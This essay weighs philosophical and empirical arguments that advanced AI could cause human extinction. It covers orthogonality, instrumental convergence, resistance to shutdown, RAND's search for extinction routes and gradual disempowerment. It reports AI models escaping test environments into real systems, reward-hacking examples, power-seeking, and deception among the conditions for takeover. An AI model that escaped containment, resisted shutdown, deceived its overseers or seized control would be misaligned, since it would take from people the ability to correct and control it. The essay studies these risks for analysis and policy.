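# Human Extinction and Artificial Intelligence: The Philosophical Arguments and What They Imply for Priorities

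## What human extinction means, and the argument for putting AI first

Human extinction is the disappearance of every member of *Homo sapiens*. Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that advanced artificial intelligence could cause it, and some of them conclude that governments, charities and researchers should put preventing it ahead of most of their other goals. Some critics doubt that AI could kill everyone, others doubt that anyone can estimate the probability, and some philosophers dispute how bad the lasting absence of humans would be.

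The best-known expression of the worry is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories said that preventing extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside" other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a preamble explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short text might open the discussion. The sentence doesn't define extinction,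 give its probability or explain why it would be bad. Because "alongside" doesn't rank the dangers, someone can sign the sentence and still think nuclear war is more urgent.

The question returned to the news on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure of the race, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also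 thought that private companies should not make such a decision alone. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, agreed publicly that AI could kill all humans and personally estimated the chance at more than one in ten within a decade. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* also quotes him as saying that he considers the risk from present models low.

Many people suspected that the warnings were salesmanship. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* reports that some sceptics think frightening warnings make AI look powerful and worth investing in. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* likewise treats the extinction story as one that the industry has imposed. The suspicion doesn't fit Coxon well. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left after four months,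 before any of his Anthropic shares vested. He also told an interviewer that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he feared what the race would do later. In any case, a company can profit from a true warning, so the motives of the people who give it are weak evidence of whether it is true.

Their warning is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of cognitive work. Hubinger expects the danger to come from superintelligent systems that arise when AI repeatedly improves itself.

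An AI is misaligned if it pursues aims that its makers did not intend and would reject. In his 2002 essay *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and does so by turning all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines extinction strictly, as the point at which no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A disaster that killed 99 per cent of eight billion people would not meet this definition, because 80 million would still be alive, roughly the population of Germany. If people could no longer have children, humanity would still not be extinct until the last person died.

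Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from two other permanent outcomes. In an irreversible civilisational collapse, people survive but permanently lose the capacity to maintain or rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people may be numerous and even prosperous, but they have lost all real influence over the future and any realistic way of regaining it.

Bostrom's term "existential catastrophe" covers all of these. In 2002 he defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he divided the category into four classes based on technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest productive power and control over nature that any civilisation could achieve. Humanity might die out before reaching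 maturity, survive but stagnate below it for ever, reach it in a form so flawed that only a small part of the possible value is realised, or reach it with good prospects and later ruin them.

Evidence for one of these outcomes is often poor evidence for another. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Someone worried about the collapse of power grids and payment systems can reasonably cite this as some evidence that AI could do serious damage through networks. To argue that the collapse would be irreversible, they would also have to explain why the survivors would never rebuild, and Bostrom says that any plausible account of permanent collapse needs such an explanation. To argue for extinction, they would have to go further still, because people live scattered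 across the planet and some depend very little on electricity or banks, so whatever brings down the grid must be joined by something that also reaches them.

Disempowerment requires different evidence. Ministries, courts and firms could hand over one decision after another to AI systems, each time for a sensible reason, until no institution can take the decisions back. Statistics on how much people delegate would be relevant to this possibility, but not to whether AI could design a pathogen that kills everyone. Proof that AI could design one would not be evidence about delegation either. Delegation also does not amount to disempowerment while people can still revoke it.

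An existential catastrophe need not involve mass death. Bostrom mentions, for example, a stable world regime that blocks further technological change and stays in power through ubiquitous surveillance. Evidence that AI makes such surveillance cheap would raise the probability of existential catastrophe but might not change the probability of extinction.

Probability estimates also need to distinguish extinction from other outcomes. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives extinction from AI a chance of 2 per cent, irreversible collapse 3 per cent and permanent disempowerment 7 per cent. These figures cannot simply be added, because one future may contain several of the outcomes. The chance of at least one is between 7 per cent (if the less likely outcomes occur only in futures that also contain disempowerment) and 12 per cent (if no future contains more than one). A newspaper that reported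 12 per cent as the chance of human extinction would be giving six times this person's estimate.

Some critics think the whole category is misconceived. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, attacks Bostrom for setting the bar so high that genocides, world wars and mass enslavement do not count as existential. Bostrom did write that, from the standpoint of humankind as a whole, even the worst past calamities are "mere ripples", though he also wrote that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable. His definition seems defensible as a way to classify disasters by scale and permanence, and a genocide is no less evil for falling outside it. The objection is stronger against anyone who reads the classification as a ranking of moral importance, because such a ranking depends on how much the long future is worth, which no definition can establish.

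### Two meanings of "human"

The phrase "human extinction" is also ambiguous. In everyday speech a human is a member of *Homo sapiens*, but much of the philosophical literature uses the word more broadly. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, where intelligence is the capacity to develop language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He does so because he sees no special reason to think that the biological species is what people have reason to value. In his view, if our descendants changed themselves so much that they could no longer interbreed with us, this might not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defends the view that effects on the far future matter most in today's most important decisions. It also counts descendants as human if their moral status is at least comparable to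 ours, even if they belong to another species or are not biological.

Two imaginary futures show the difference. In one, the last member of *Homo sapiens* dies peacefully in 2200, and conscious digital minds descended from human ones carry on with science, friendship and music. Humanity is then extinct on the strict meaning but flourishing on the wide one. In the other, governments permanently ban digital minds and the re-engineering of the human body, and *Homo sapiens* lives on for another million years. Humanity has then survived on the strict meaning, but Bostrom holds that permanently closing off such a transformation "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe".

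So two people can both say that human extinction must be avoided while one works to prevent the future that the other is trying to build. The philosopher Émile P. Torres argues that people who welcome the replacement of our species by digital successors favor human extinction in the ordinary sense, even if they say they oppose it.

The wide meaning also causes trouble in the debate about AI. A misaligned superintelligence that killed everyone and went on to do its own science would have language, technology and perhaps a culture. Read literally, Bostrom's 2013 definition might include it as a continuation of humanity. He does not regard every such outcome as benign. One of his examples of a flawed future is a world in which machines without consciousness replace biological minds, leaving great wealth and nobody to enjoy it. But under this classification, the deaths of eight billion people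 would not settle whether humanity had gone extinct, because that would depend on what the machines were like. Greaves and MacAskill's condition on moral status rules out successors who do not matter morally, but a murderous successor might still meet it. Whether any AI successor could make up for the loss of humanity is a separate moral question, and to keep it separate, "extinction" without a qualifier is best read in the strict sense, as the end of *Homo sapiens*.

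### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres also distinguishes going extinct, the process of dying out, from being extinct, the lasting state in which there are no people. The distinction resembles the one between dying and being dead. A person may fear dying painfully but not being dead, or may fear both.

Let *D* stand for the badness of the process and *L* for the badness of the lasting absence. The badness of extinction is then *D* + *L*, and the main positions in the literature differ over *L*:

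- On equivalence views *L* is zero. Extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths that it involves.
- On further-loss views *L* is greater than zero. The absence of humans is a loss over and above any harm done on the way to it.
- On pro-extinction views *L* is less than zero. A world without humans would be better than one in which they continue, although this need not justify anyone in bringing it about.

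Torres illustrates the disagreement with a graph that plots the badness of a catastrophe against the share of humanity it kills. Nearly everyone, including most people who hold pro-extinction views, agrees that the line rises as the deaths increase, but they disagree about what happens at 100 per cent. Equivalence theorists think the line levels off, because nobody remains to suffer or to miss anything. Further-loss theorists think it jumps, perhaps modestly or perhaps, as the British philosopher Derek Parfit believed, by far more than it had risen before. People with pro-extinction views think the line falls, though not necessarily to zero, since someone who thinks the world would be better off without humans can still regard their violent death as an appalling way to bring that about.

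To consider *L* on its own, imagine that everyone freely decides to have no children and the last people die in comfortable old age. *D* is close to zero, so an equivalence theorist finds little to regret. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest conceivable crime. David Benatar, a contemporary philosopher who believes that coming into existence is always a harm, thinks this is the acceptable way for humanity to end.

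Nearly all these writers would condemn a superintelligence that killed everyone by force, but they disagree widely about how much worse that would be than an AI disaster that killed 99 per cent of humanity. For an equivalence theorist who simply counts deaths, killing everyone adds 80 million deaths to a toll of 7.92 billion, which makes it about 1 per cent worse. A further-loss theorist of Parfit's kind thinks the difference between the two disasters is far greater than the loss of the first 7.92 billion lives. The two theorists could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about how much more society should spend to prevent the total disaster than the nearly total one.

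### The priority argument

With these terms in place, the case for putting AI first can be set out as four premises and a conclusion.

1. Advanced AI could cause human extinction.
2. The probability that it will do so is not negligible.
3. Human extinction would be exceptionally bad, in a way that no other disaster is.
4. People can reduce the risk by acting now.
5. Therefore, reducing this risk should come before most other aims.

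The premises alone do not establish the conclusion, because a risk can be real, grave and reducible while some other use of the same money and talent does more good. The argument also needs a principle for comparing efforts. Bostrom proposes one, Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. He presents it as a rule of thumb for people who want to benefit humanity as a whole, and he accepts that there are other moral ends. The signatories of 2023 needed much less, because if AI might kill eight billion people, that is reason enough to place it alongside pandemics and nuclear war, whatever one thinks about the generations who would never be born.

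Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, disputes premise 1 in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He thinks machines will presumably become superintelligent one day. But he argues that superintelligence and a motive to take over are not enough to explain how every human being would die, and he has never seen anyone convincingly supply the rest of the explanation. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, objects to premise 2. He told the news agency AFP that percentage forecasts of doom are "absolutely unscientific", although he too wants governments to regulate.

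Premise 3 rests on moral philosophy, and no discovery about AI could establish it. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper concedes this. People who care about improving lives, but see no value in creating more good lives, will not count the missing generations as such a great loss. People who expect the long future to contain more bad than good may even think early extinction is the lesser evil.

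Some of the people most worried about AI give reasons to doubt premise 4. Hubinger says that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Coxon places his hope in agreements between the companies and perhaps a temporary ban on making models more capable. Marcus thinks that a decade of warnings has mainly brought investors' money to the companies and concentrated power in them. If he is right, some efforts to reduce the risk have increased it, as Bostrom had already warned that clumsy attempts at prevention could. The premise is therefore only as strong as the particular measure proposed, and anyone defending it has to specify that measure.

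The argument also works only if "extinction" means the same thing in premises 1 and 3. Evidence about pathogens or weapons supports premise 1 in the strict sense, the death of every member of *Homo sapiens*. The largest estimates of how much would be lost count the lives of all possible descendants, including digital ones, and so support premise 3 in the wide sense. An AI that killed everyone and left nothing of value behind would cause extinction in both senses. If it left successors whose lives were worth living, premise 1 would be true as stated, but a defender of premise 3 could no longer count the whole long future as lost.

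## How AI could bring about extinction, and what stands in the way

Anyone who claims that advanced AI could kill every human has to explain why an AI system would act against people and how it would kill all of them. The usual arguments about misaligned goals address the first question. Marcus's complaint is mainly about the second, because he says nobody has convincingly explained how every human would die.

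In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to reconstruct the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones. The two sides disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, and rarely about present facts. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence cannot be controlled, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They differ over how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are an unusual sample, but evidence could narrow their dispute.

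### Whether intelligence limits goals

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives the best-known argument for why an AI might wipe out humanity, in three steps. First, any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence need not care about people. Second, whatever its goal is, it will have reason to stay switched on, keep that goal and acquire resources. Third, if it is powerful enough, it will therefore get rid of people, because they might interfere with it and because they use, and are made of, matter that it could use itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On their view, as *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) summarises it, people would be obstacles even to a machine that did not hate them and had a goal as trivial as making paperclips.

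Bostrom calls the first step the orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence and goals can vary independently. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that he uses "intelligence" in two senses. When he predicts that a superintelligence would escape human control, he means general intelligence like ours, but much greater. When he argues that intelligence can serve any goal, he means skill at finding means to a given end. A chess program has this skill without being able to evaluate whether winning is worthwhile, but it also can't do anything except play chess. People reflect on their goals, and someone brought up to count grains of sand might decide to stop. So Müller and Cannon think that a system general enough to escape control could also reconsider its goals, and that a system unable to do so would probably be too narrow to threaten humanity.

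The objection shows that Bostrom cannot derive his thesis from a definition, but the thesis could still be true. A system that reflects on whether to keep making paperclips has to use some standard, and if its only goal is to make paperclips, it will conclude that it should continue. Müller and Cannon need the further claim that reflection leads any sufficiently intelligent mind towards moral goals. Some philosophers accept this claim, but highly intelligent people have reflected on their aims and stayed cruel. A system could also understand morality in detail without being motivated to act on it, as a swindler can understand honesty.

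Even if the orthogonality thesis is true, it shows only that a hostile AI is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes writers for moving from the claim that nothing guarantees a moral AI to the much stronger claim that a hostile AI is likely. Companies train their systems to be helpful rather than choosing goals at random, so the likelihood of a hostile AI depends a good deal on how reliably training produces the goals they intend.

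AI training sometimes fails in small ways, and the philosopher Thorstad (2026) collects examples in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. One agent was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Another had learned to open chests with keys, but in a new environment it kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that such failures would scale up to catastrophe, because many of them involve very simple systems, and any current language model can explain why hoarding keys and ignoring the chests is a mistake. He told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave the correct moral reasons.

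His test is good evidence that the model understood the instruction as a person would. It is much weaker evidence about the motives of a more capable system, which could give the same answer while having quite different aims. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape the character of the company's model Claude have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model that answers well in familiar situations may therefore still behave badly in unfamiliar ones.

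Thorstad's other point still holds despite this evidence. An AI that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but harmless. A misaligned AI would cause a catastrophe only if it gave far too little weight to the disempowerment of humanity, or valued something else so much that it outweighed everything people would lose. Evidence that training produces minor misalignment is not yet evidence that it will produce misalignment this severe.

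### Why most goals might favour power

Bostrom's second step is the instrumental convergence thesis. He argues that many intelligent agents would probably pursue things such as survival and resources, because these would help them achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.

The inference from an AI finding power useful to its seeking power is shaky. The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire might well help him get what he wants, yet he is not at all likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he could fail. An AI whose only goal was to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop on the way and improve its own mind. Thorstad adds that he has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and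 the law. For catastrophe, an AI would have to seek power to an extent that permanently disempowers humanity, which is a far stronger claim than that it would find power useful.

Gallow tests instrumental convergence by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. If Sia has *n* options, he finds three kinds that she will choose with a probability above 1/*n*: those that leave less to chance, those that preserve her present desires, and those that give her more choices later. He finds no general tendency towards survival, resources or self-improvement. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the tendency to preserve desires, arguing that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that drops a goal has not neglected the means to any goal it still has.

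Other researchers have tried to prove that most agents would resist being shut down. Thorstad examines the best-known proof, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). A simple example shows its basic idea. Suppose an AI can either shut down for good or stay on and settle in one of two rooms, and each of these three outcomes has a different reward. Shutdown is best in a third of the possible rankings of the outcomes, so the AI does better by staying on in the other two thirds. With 99 rooms, shutdown would be best in only one ranking in a hundred.

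Thorstad replies with an example he calls Dreamland. He replaces the single shutdown state with a closed region of 100 harmless states, in each of which the AI counts sheep in a slightly different way. With two rooms outside, the best state lies in Dreamland in 100 of every 102 cases, so by the same reasoning nearly every AI would go there and stay. This may sound absurd because a real agent would regard all the sheep-counting as much the same. But then we can infer little about what an agent values from the number of states, which Turner's argument depends on. Thorstad's objection doesn't affect the simpler argument that a machine usually can't finish its work once someone has turned it off.

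*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the thesis that they will. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. If one option leaves open everything that another does and more, an agent that maximises expected utility never does worse by taking it. In practice, options rarely overlap so completely, and when they don't, it may be impossible to rank them by power.

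To illustrate one of Tarsney's proofs with numbers, suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes. It can either rule one out, leaving the other nine equally likely, or make one three times as likely as each of the others (3/12 against 1/12). If the agent considers nine outcomes perfect (utility 1) and one worthless (utility 0), it will rule out the worthless one, for an expected utility of 1 rather than 11/12. If it cares about only one outcome, it will make that one likelier, since a 1/4 chance is better than 1/9. Someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals therefore cannot predict which option it will take.

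The difficulty fades as power becomes absolute. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would get whatever it most wanted, so nearly every agent would like to have such power. Whether an agent would take a risk to get it depends on what the agent already has. Suppose a successful grab for power gives it its best outcome, worth 1, and a failed one gives it its worst, worth 0. If cooperating with people already gives it 0.9, it gains by trying only if its chance of success exceeds 90 per cent. That threshold falls to 10 per cent if cooperation gives it only 0.1. Tarsney therefore thinks convergence is most useful for predicting the behaviour of an AI with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and may be of little use in a world where many strong agents hold one another in check.

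He also notes that one agent's power, in his sense, need not reduce anyone else's. If friends ordering a pizza will each accept any topping another suggests, each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict begins when agents want different things and will not defer to one another.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) offers a reply to Gallow that doesn't depend on random desires. Roughly, if people can override an AI, they can stop it from finishing any task that takes time, so it has some reason to treat their veto as a drawback. The paper concedes that the size of this drawback is an open question. This is a large concession because Thorstad can agree that every AI has some reason to avoid interference and still object that the reason isn't strong enough to make it overthrow humanity.

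Writers on both sides often treat an AI as maximising a single quantity. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* objects that evolved agents, including humans, have no single utility function. AI systems did not evolve in that way, so the objection is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to predict how future systems will behave from the theory of ideal maximisers alone. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a related point about nation-states, which seek power without obliterating all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least modestly about foreigners' welfare. How well similar concern from an AI would protect people depends on how much the AI would have to give up to spare them. An AI with slight concern for humanity might leave us an island, but not a whole planet that it wanted to use for something else.

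*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) sensibly concludes that the philosophical criticism does not remove the safety concern but changes "the empirical burden", because researchers now have to find out how strongly particular systems show these tendencies. The paper uses a test called InstrumentalEval, which has six kinds of task based on the classic drives. Another model scores each response from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as instrumental reasoning. The test measures only what a model writes, so it could flag a model that writes about avoiding shutdown but would not act to avoid it, and miss one that hides its aims.

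### From a misaligned system to a disaster

Suppose that some AI systems do seek power. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written one of the most careful versions of the argument, breaks the rest of the way into separate premises. As Thorstad presents them, they are that by 2070:

1. People will be able to build powerful AI agents at an affordable cost.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
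3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow into the full disempowerment of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

The first two premises look stronger than they did when Carlsmith wrote. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models now succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour, and METR finds that it is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The tasks largely involve software, so they do not directly measure the ability to outmanoeuvre governments, but Carlsmith's date of 2070 no longer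 seems too early. The evidence on generalisation somewhat supports the third premise. The fourth and fifth depend on how strongly an AI would tend to seek power, which remains unsettled.

Carlsmith's argument concludes that people lose control, and none of its six premises mentions anyone's death. Reaching the conclusion that humans go extinct requires further argument.

There are also obstacles between the premises. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a possible sequence in which successive barriers fail. Developers fail to align a system. They miss the problem in their evaluations, or find it and deploy the system anyway. Access controls do not contain the system, governance does not restrain the organisations that use it, and nobody intervenes in time. Finally, the survivors cannot preserve or restore what they need. Any barrier that works against the actual danger could interrupt the sequence.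 For example, a badly aligned system may do little harm if it has few permissions, and a dangerous one may never leave the laboratory.

An off switch is one barrier to extinction. It works well if operators notice the danger while the system is still running on machines they control. It works less well if copies are running in several countries, if other software has already acted on the system's outputs and may continue the process without it, or if a hospital or power company cannot do without the system.

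The barriers may also fail together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of six barriers fails one time in ten. If their failures are independent, all six fail one time in a million. But suppose developers use the same AI model to evaluate new systems, monitor them and advise on emergencies, and that one time in a thousand, a flaw in that model disables all six barriers. Total failure is then about a thousand times more likely. This is why Sienicki and Sienicki warn against judging safety by the number of checks. They also point out that a person could misuse an AI that does exactly what it is told. The alignment barrier would then offer no protection, and the debate about convergence would be irrelevant.

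### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. They investigated whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer writes that they started from the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove this by examining three familiar dangers.

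The team expected a nuclear war to be catastrophic but to leave survivors. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, the explosions could not reach everyone. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all of the world's farmland.

The RAND researchers took pandemics more seriously. Vermeer writes that a combination of pathogens could probably be designed to kill nearly everyone infected, and that AI could help them spread quickly. The main difficulty would be reaching communities that shut themselves off, which an AI would have to do in some other way. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report's conclusion that the researchers could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk but "cannot rule out the possibility".

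If AI merely accelerated ordinary global warming, people could move, if necessary as far as the poles. But deliberately mass-producing much more potent greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The researchers accept that this is "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but add that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in this.

People who cite RAND as having shown that AI cannot kill everyone have therefore misread the study. The authors found one physical means that would be sufficient and another that they could not exclude. Their doubts are about whether an AI could carry out such a plan, and they name four things that it would need:

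- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control over the key physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help and do not notice in time;
- the ability to keep operating without humans to maintain it.

The last condition matters because AI now depends on people for electricity, repairs and spare parts. An AI that killed its maintainers too soon would probably stop working before it reached the isolated survivors. If it had any long-term goal, it would have good reason to wait until robots could do the maintenance. Building that many robots would be hard to overlook, though people might welcome it.

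The first condition fits awkwardly with the argument from misaligned goals, in which the AI has nothing against people. Bostrom can reply that the AI would seek our extinction as a means of removing a threat. But self-defence may give it a reason to kill billions without giving it a reason to hunt down the last few thousand, because a band of survivors living on fish and seabirds could not switch off a superintelligence.

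Competition for resources better explains why an AI would kill the last survivors. An AI that wanted the whole surface of the Earth for its own industry could kill every human as a side effect, just as a city draining a marsh kills the frogs. RAND concludes that extinction is not plausible unless someone intends it, but it studied only three scenarios, none of which involved an AI rebuilding the planet for its own purposes. The intention could also come from humans, such as a sect or a tyrant who wanted everyone dead, and they would need an AI that obeyed them rather than a misaligned one.

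### Counting the survivors

Vermeer's arithmetic shows that even a terrible disaster could fall far short of extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive, and he thinks that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. If the number needed is 4,000, a disaster would have to kill 99.99995 per cent of humanity to bring the population down to that level. After the pathogen, something would still have to kill 99.5 per cent of the survivors.

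Whether a disease could cause extinction depends on how many people it reaches as well as the share of infected people it kills. If a pathogen killed everyone it infected but one person in a thousand never encountered it, eight million people would survive. It could kill them only by spreading further, not by becoming more lethal, which is why isolated communities matter so much in RAND's analysis.

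The survivors would be worse off than their total number suggests. Eight hundred thousand people spread across the world in groups of 100 would form 8,000 groups, each far smaller than Vermeer's few thousand, and the groups would have to find one another before they could count as one population. The RAND report acknowledges that the small remaining population would also be more vulnerable to the next disaster. It adds that someone could combine several methods, so that no single method would need to kill everyone. Dispersal doesn't guarantee survival either. The review *Extinction of the human species* notes that cataclysms in the Earth's past might have wiped out humans if they had happened now.

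Critics of the study reply that RAND asked the wrong question. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in a country to take it. They kill a small number, show that resistance is hopeless and accept the surrender of the rest. If an AI gained control this way, it could cause extinction later, by any means and over any period, without needing a sudden attack that catches isolated villages before they close their roads.

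This is a strong reply to the survivor sum, which assumes that the survivors are free to hide and rebuild. An AI that controlled the world's territory and communications could search for them for as long as it needed. Before harming anyone, it could also build whatever it needed to run without people. But extinction by this route is not easier overall, because the AI would first have to take control of every country and keep it. To show that it could, the critics need the contested premises about power-seeking. They must also explain why an AI that had nothing left to fear from people would go on to kill them all.

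### Means that nobody can foresee

A broader objection to RAND is that a superintelligence would use a method no one has thought of. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can be confident of losing without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves. Similarly, people might be confident that a superintelligence could kill them without knowing how.

This argument has some merit. The tomato-watering agent found a solution its designers had not planned for, and a system far more intelligent than any person would presumably surprise people more often. RAND's three scenarios are the ones people already worry about, so the list cannot be complete.

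In the chess comparison, though, the beginner knows the rules, knows that checkmate is possible from the starting position, and knows that grandmasters have beaten thousands of beginners. Nobody has a similar record of superintelligences trying to exterminate humanity. Intelligence also can't achieve everything. If physics is right that nothing travels faster than light, no intelligence could send a signal that does. Someone who argues that a superintelligence could exterminate humanity by unknown means therefore still needs a reason to think that such means exist.

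The claim that the best routes to extinction are beyond human imagination can at most limit how much a failed search should reassure people. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone gives a 50 per cent chance that a practicable route exists, and experts then look for one and find nothing. If the experts had a 50 per cent chance of finding a route that existed, the probability should fall to one third. If they had only a 10 per cent chance, because the claim is true, it should fall only to about 47 per cent. Someone who was already worried can reasonably remain worried, but because the probability falls in both cases, the failed search gives nobody a new reason to worry.

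People can test the claim that an AI could cause extinction by unforeseeable methods only indirectly, by checking whether AI systems keep finding unexpected ways around physical and institutional constraints in smaller matters, and how quickly this ability grows. They can't test it by listing the methods, since any method on the list would have been foreseen. The claim also matters less than both sides tend to assume, because RAND has already identified a physical means that would be sufficient. The harder question is whether an AI could get control of that means, conceal what it was doing and keep running after the people who maintain it were gone.

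### Sudden and slow routes

The scenarios so far involve an AI that attacks or takes over. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this kind of risk decisive, because an overwhelming event causes the catastrophe more or less at once. She contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which smaller harms such as manipulated information, cyberattacks and economic disruption build up and interact. These harms weaken institutions until a shock that society could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

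Sienicki and Sienicki explain how one failure can make others worse. Communications depend on electricity, and repairing the electricity supply depends on communications, so a breakdown in one can prolong a breakdown in the other. A country may still have its engineers, spare parts and food stores but be unable to get them where they are needed. The same connections can also help, because neighbours with working networks can send assistance. Collapse becomes irreversible only if harms accumulate faster than people repair them and destroy people's capacity to repair them later.

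Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a route to extinction without any collapse in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). States and economies have served human interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does this work more cheaply, governments and companies will depend less on people and have less reason to look after them, even if nobody intends harm. One of the paper's co-authors says in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* that humanity could go extinct gradually in this way, as well as through a sudden event caused by a rogue AI.

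The gradual route leads to extinction only if several more things happen. Disempowered people might live comfortably, supported by a system they cannot change. For them to die out, that system must also take away something they need to live, such as farmland, clean air or enough income to buy food. It must do this everywhere, including in places where people grow their own food and have little to do with the AI economy. Extinction also requires that no government, company or AI keeps even a small population alive, whether from kindness, habit or scientific curiosity.

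All of this must also continue for a very long time, unless the decline speeds up. If deprivation halved the world's population every 30 years, it would take 33 halvings, or about a thousand years, to get from eight billion people to less than one. People would have many opportunities to change course in that time, so the slow route leads to extinction only if they lose power permanently. The AI systems in charge would also have to remain indifferent for centuries, even as their design changed.

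A gradual handover of control to AI could also end in sudden extinction. A society that hands its factories, power stations and armed forces to AI, and then builds robots to maintain them, chooses to meet two of RAND's four conditions: control over physical systems and independence from human maintainers. If people are used to following these systems' advice, persuasion becomes easier too. The AI would still need an objective that led it to kill everyone, but most of the practical obstacles RAND found would be gone.

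## How probable extinction from AI is, and what the estimates can bear

There are no records of past superintelligences from which to calculate how often they cause extinction, so every published probability of extinction from AI is somebody's judgement.

Two of the best-known collections of judgements are several years old. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a months-long tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) debated threats to humanity. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* gives their median answers on AI. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed people who had published in six leading AI venues (AI Impacts, *FAQ*). It repeated the survey in 2024, but Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, still used the 2023 answers as the human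 benchmark when putting the same question to 241 language models.

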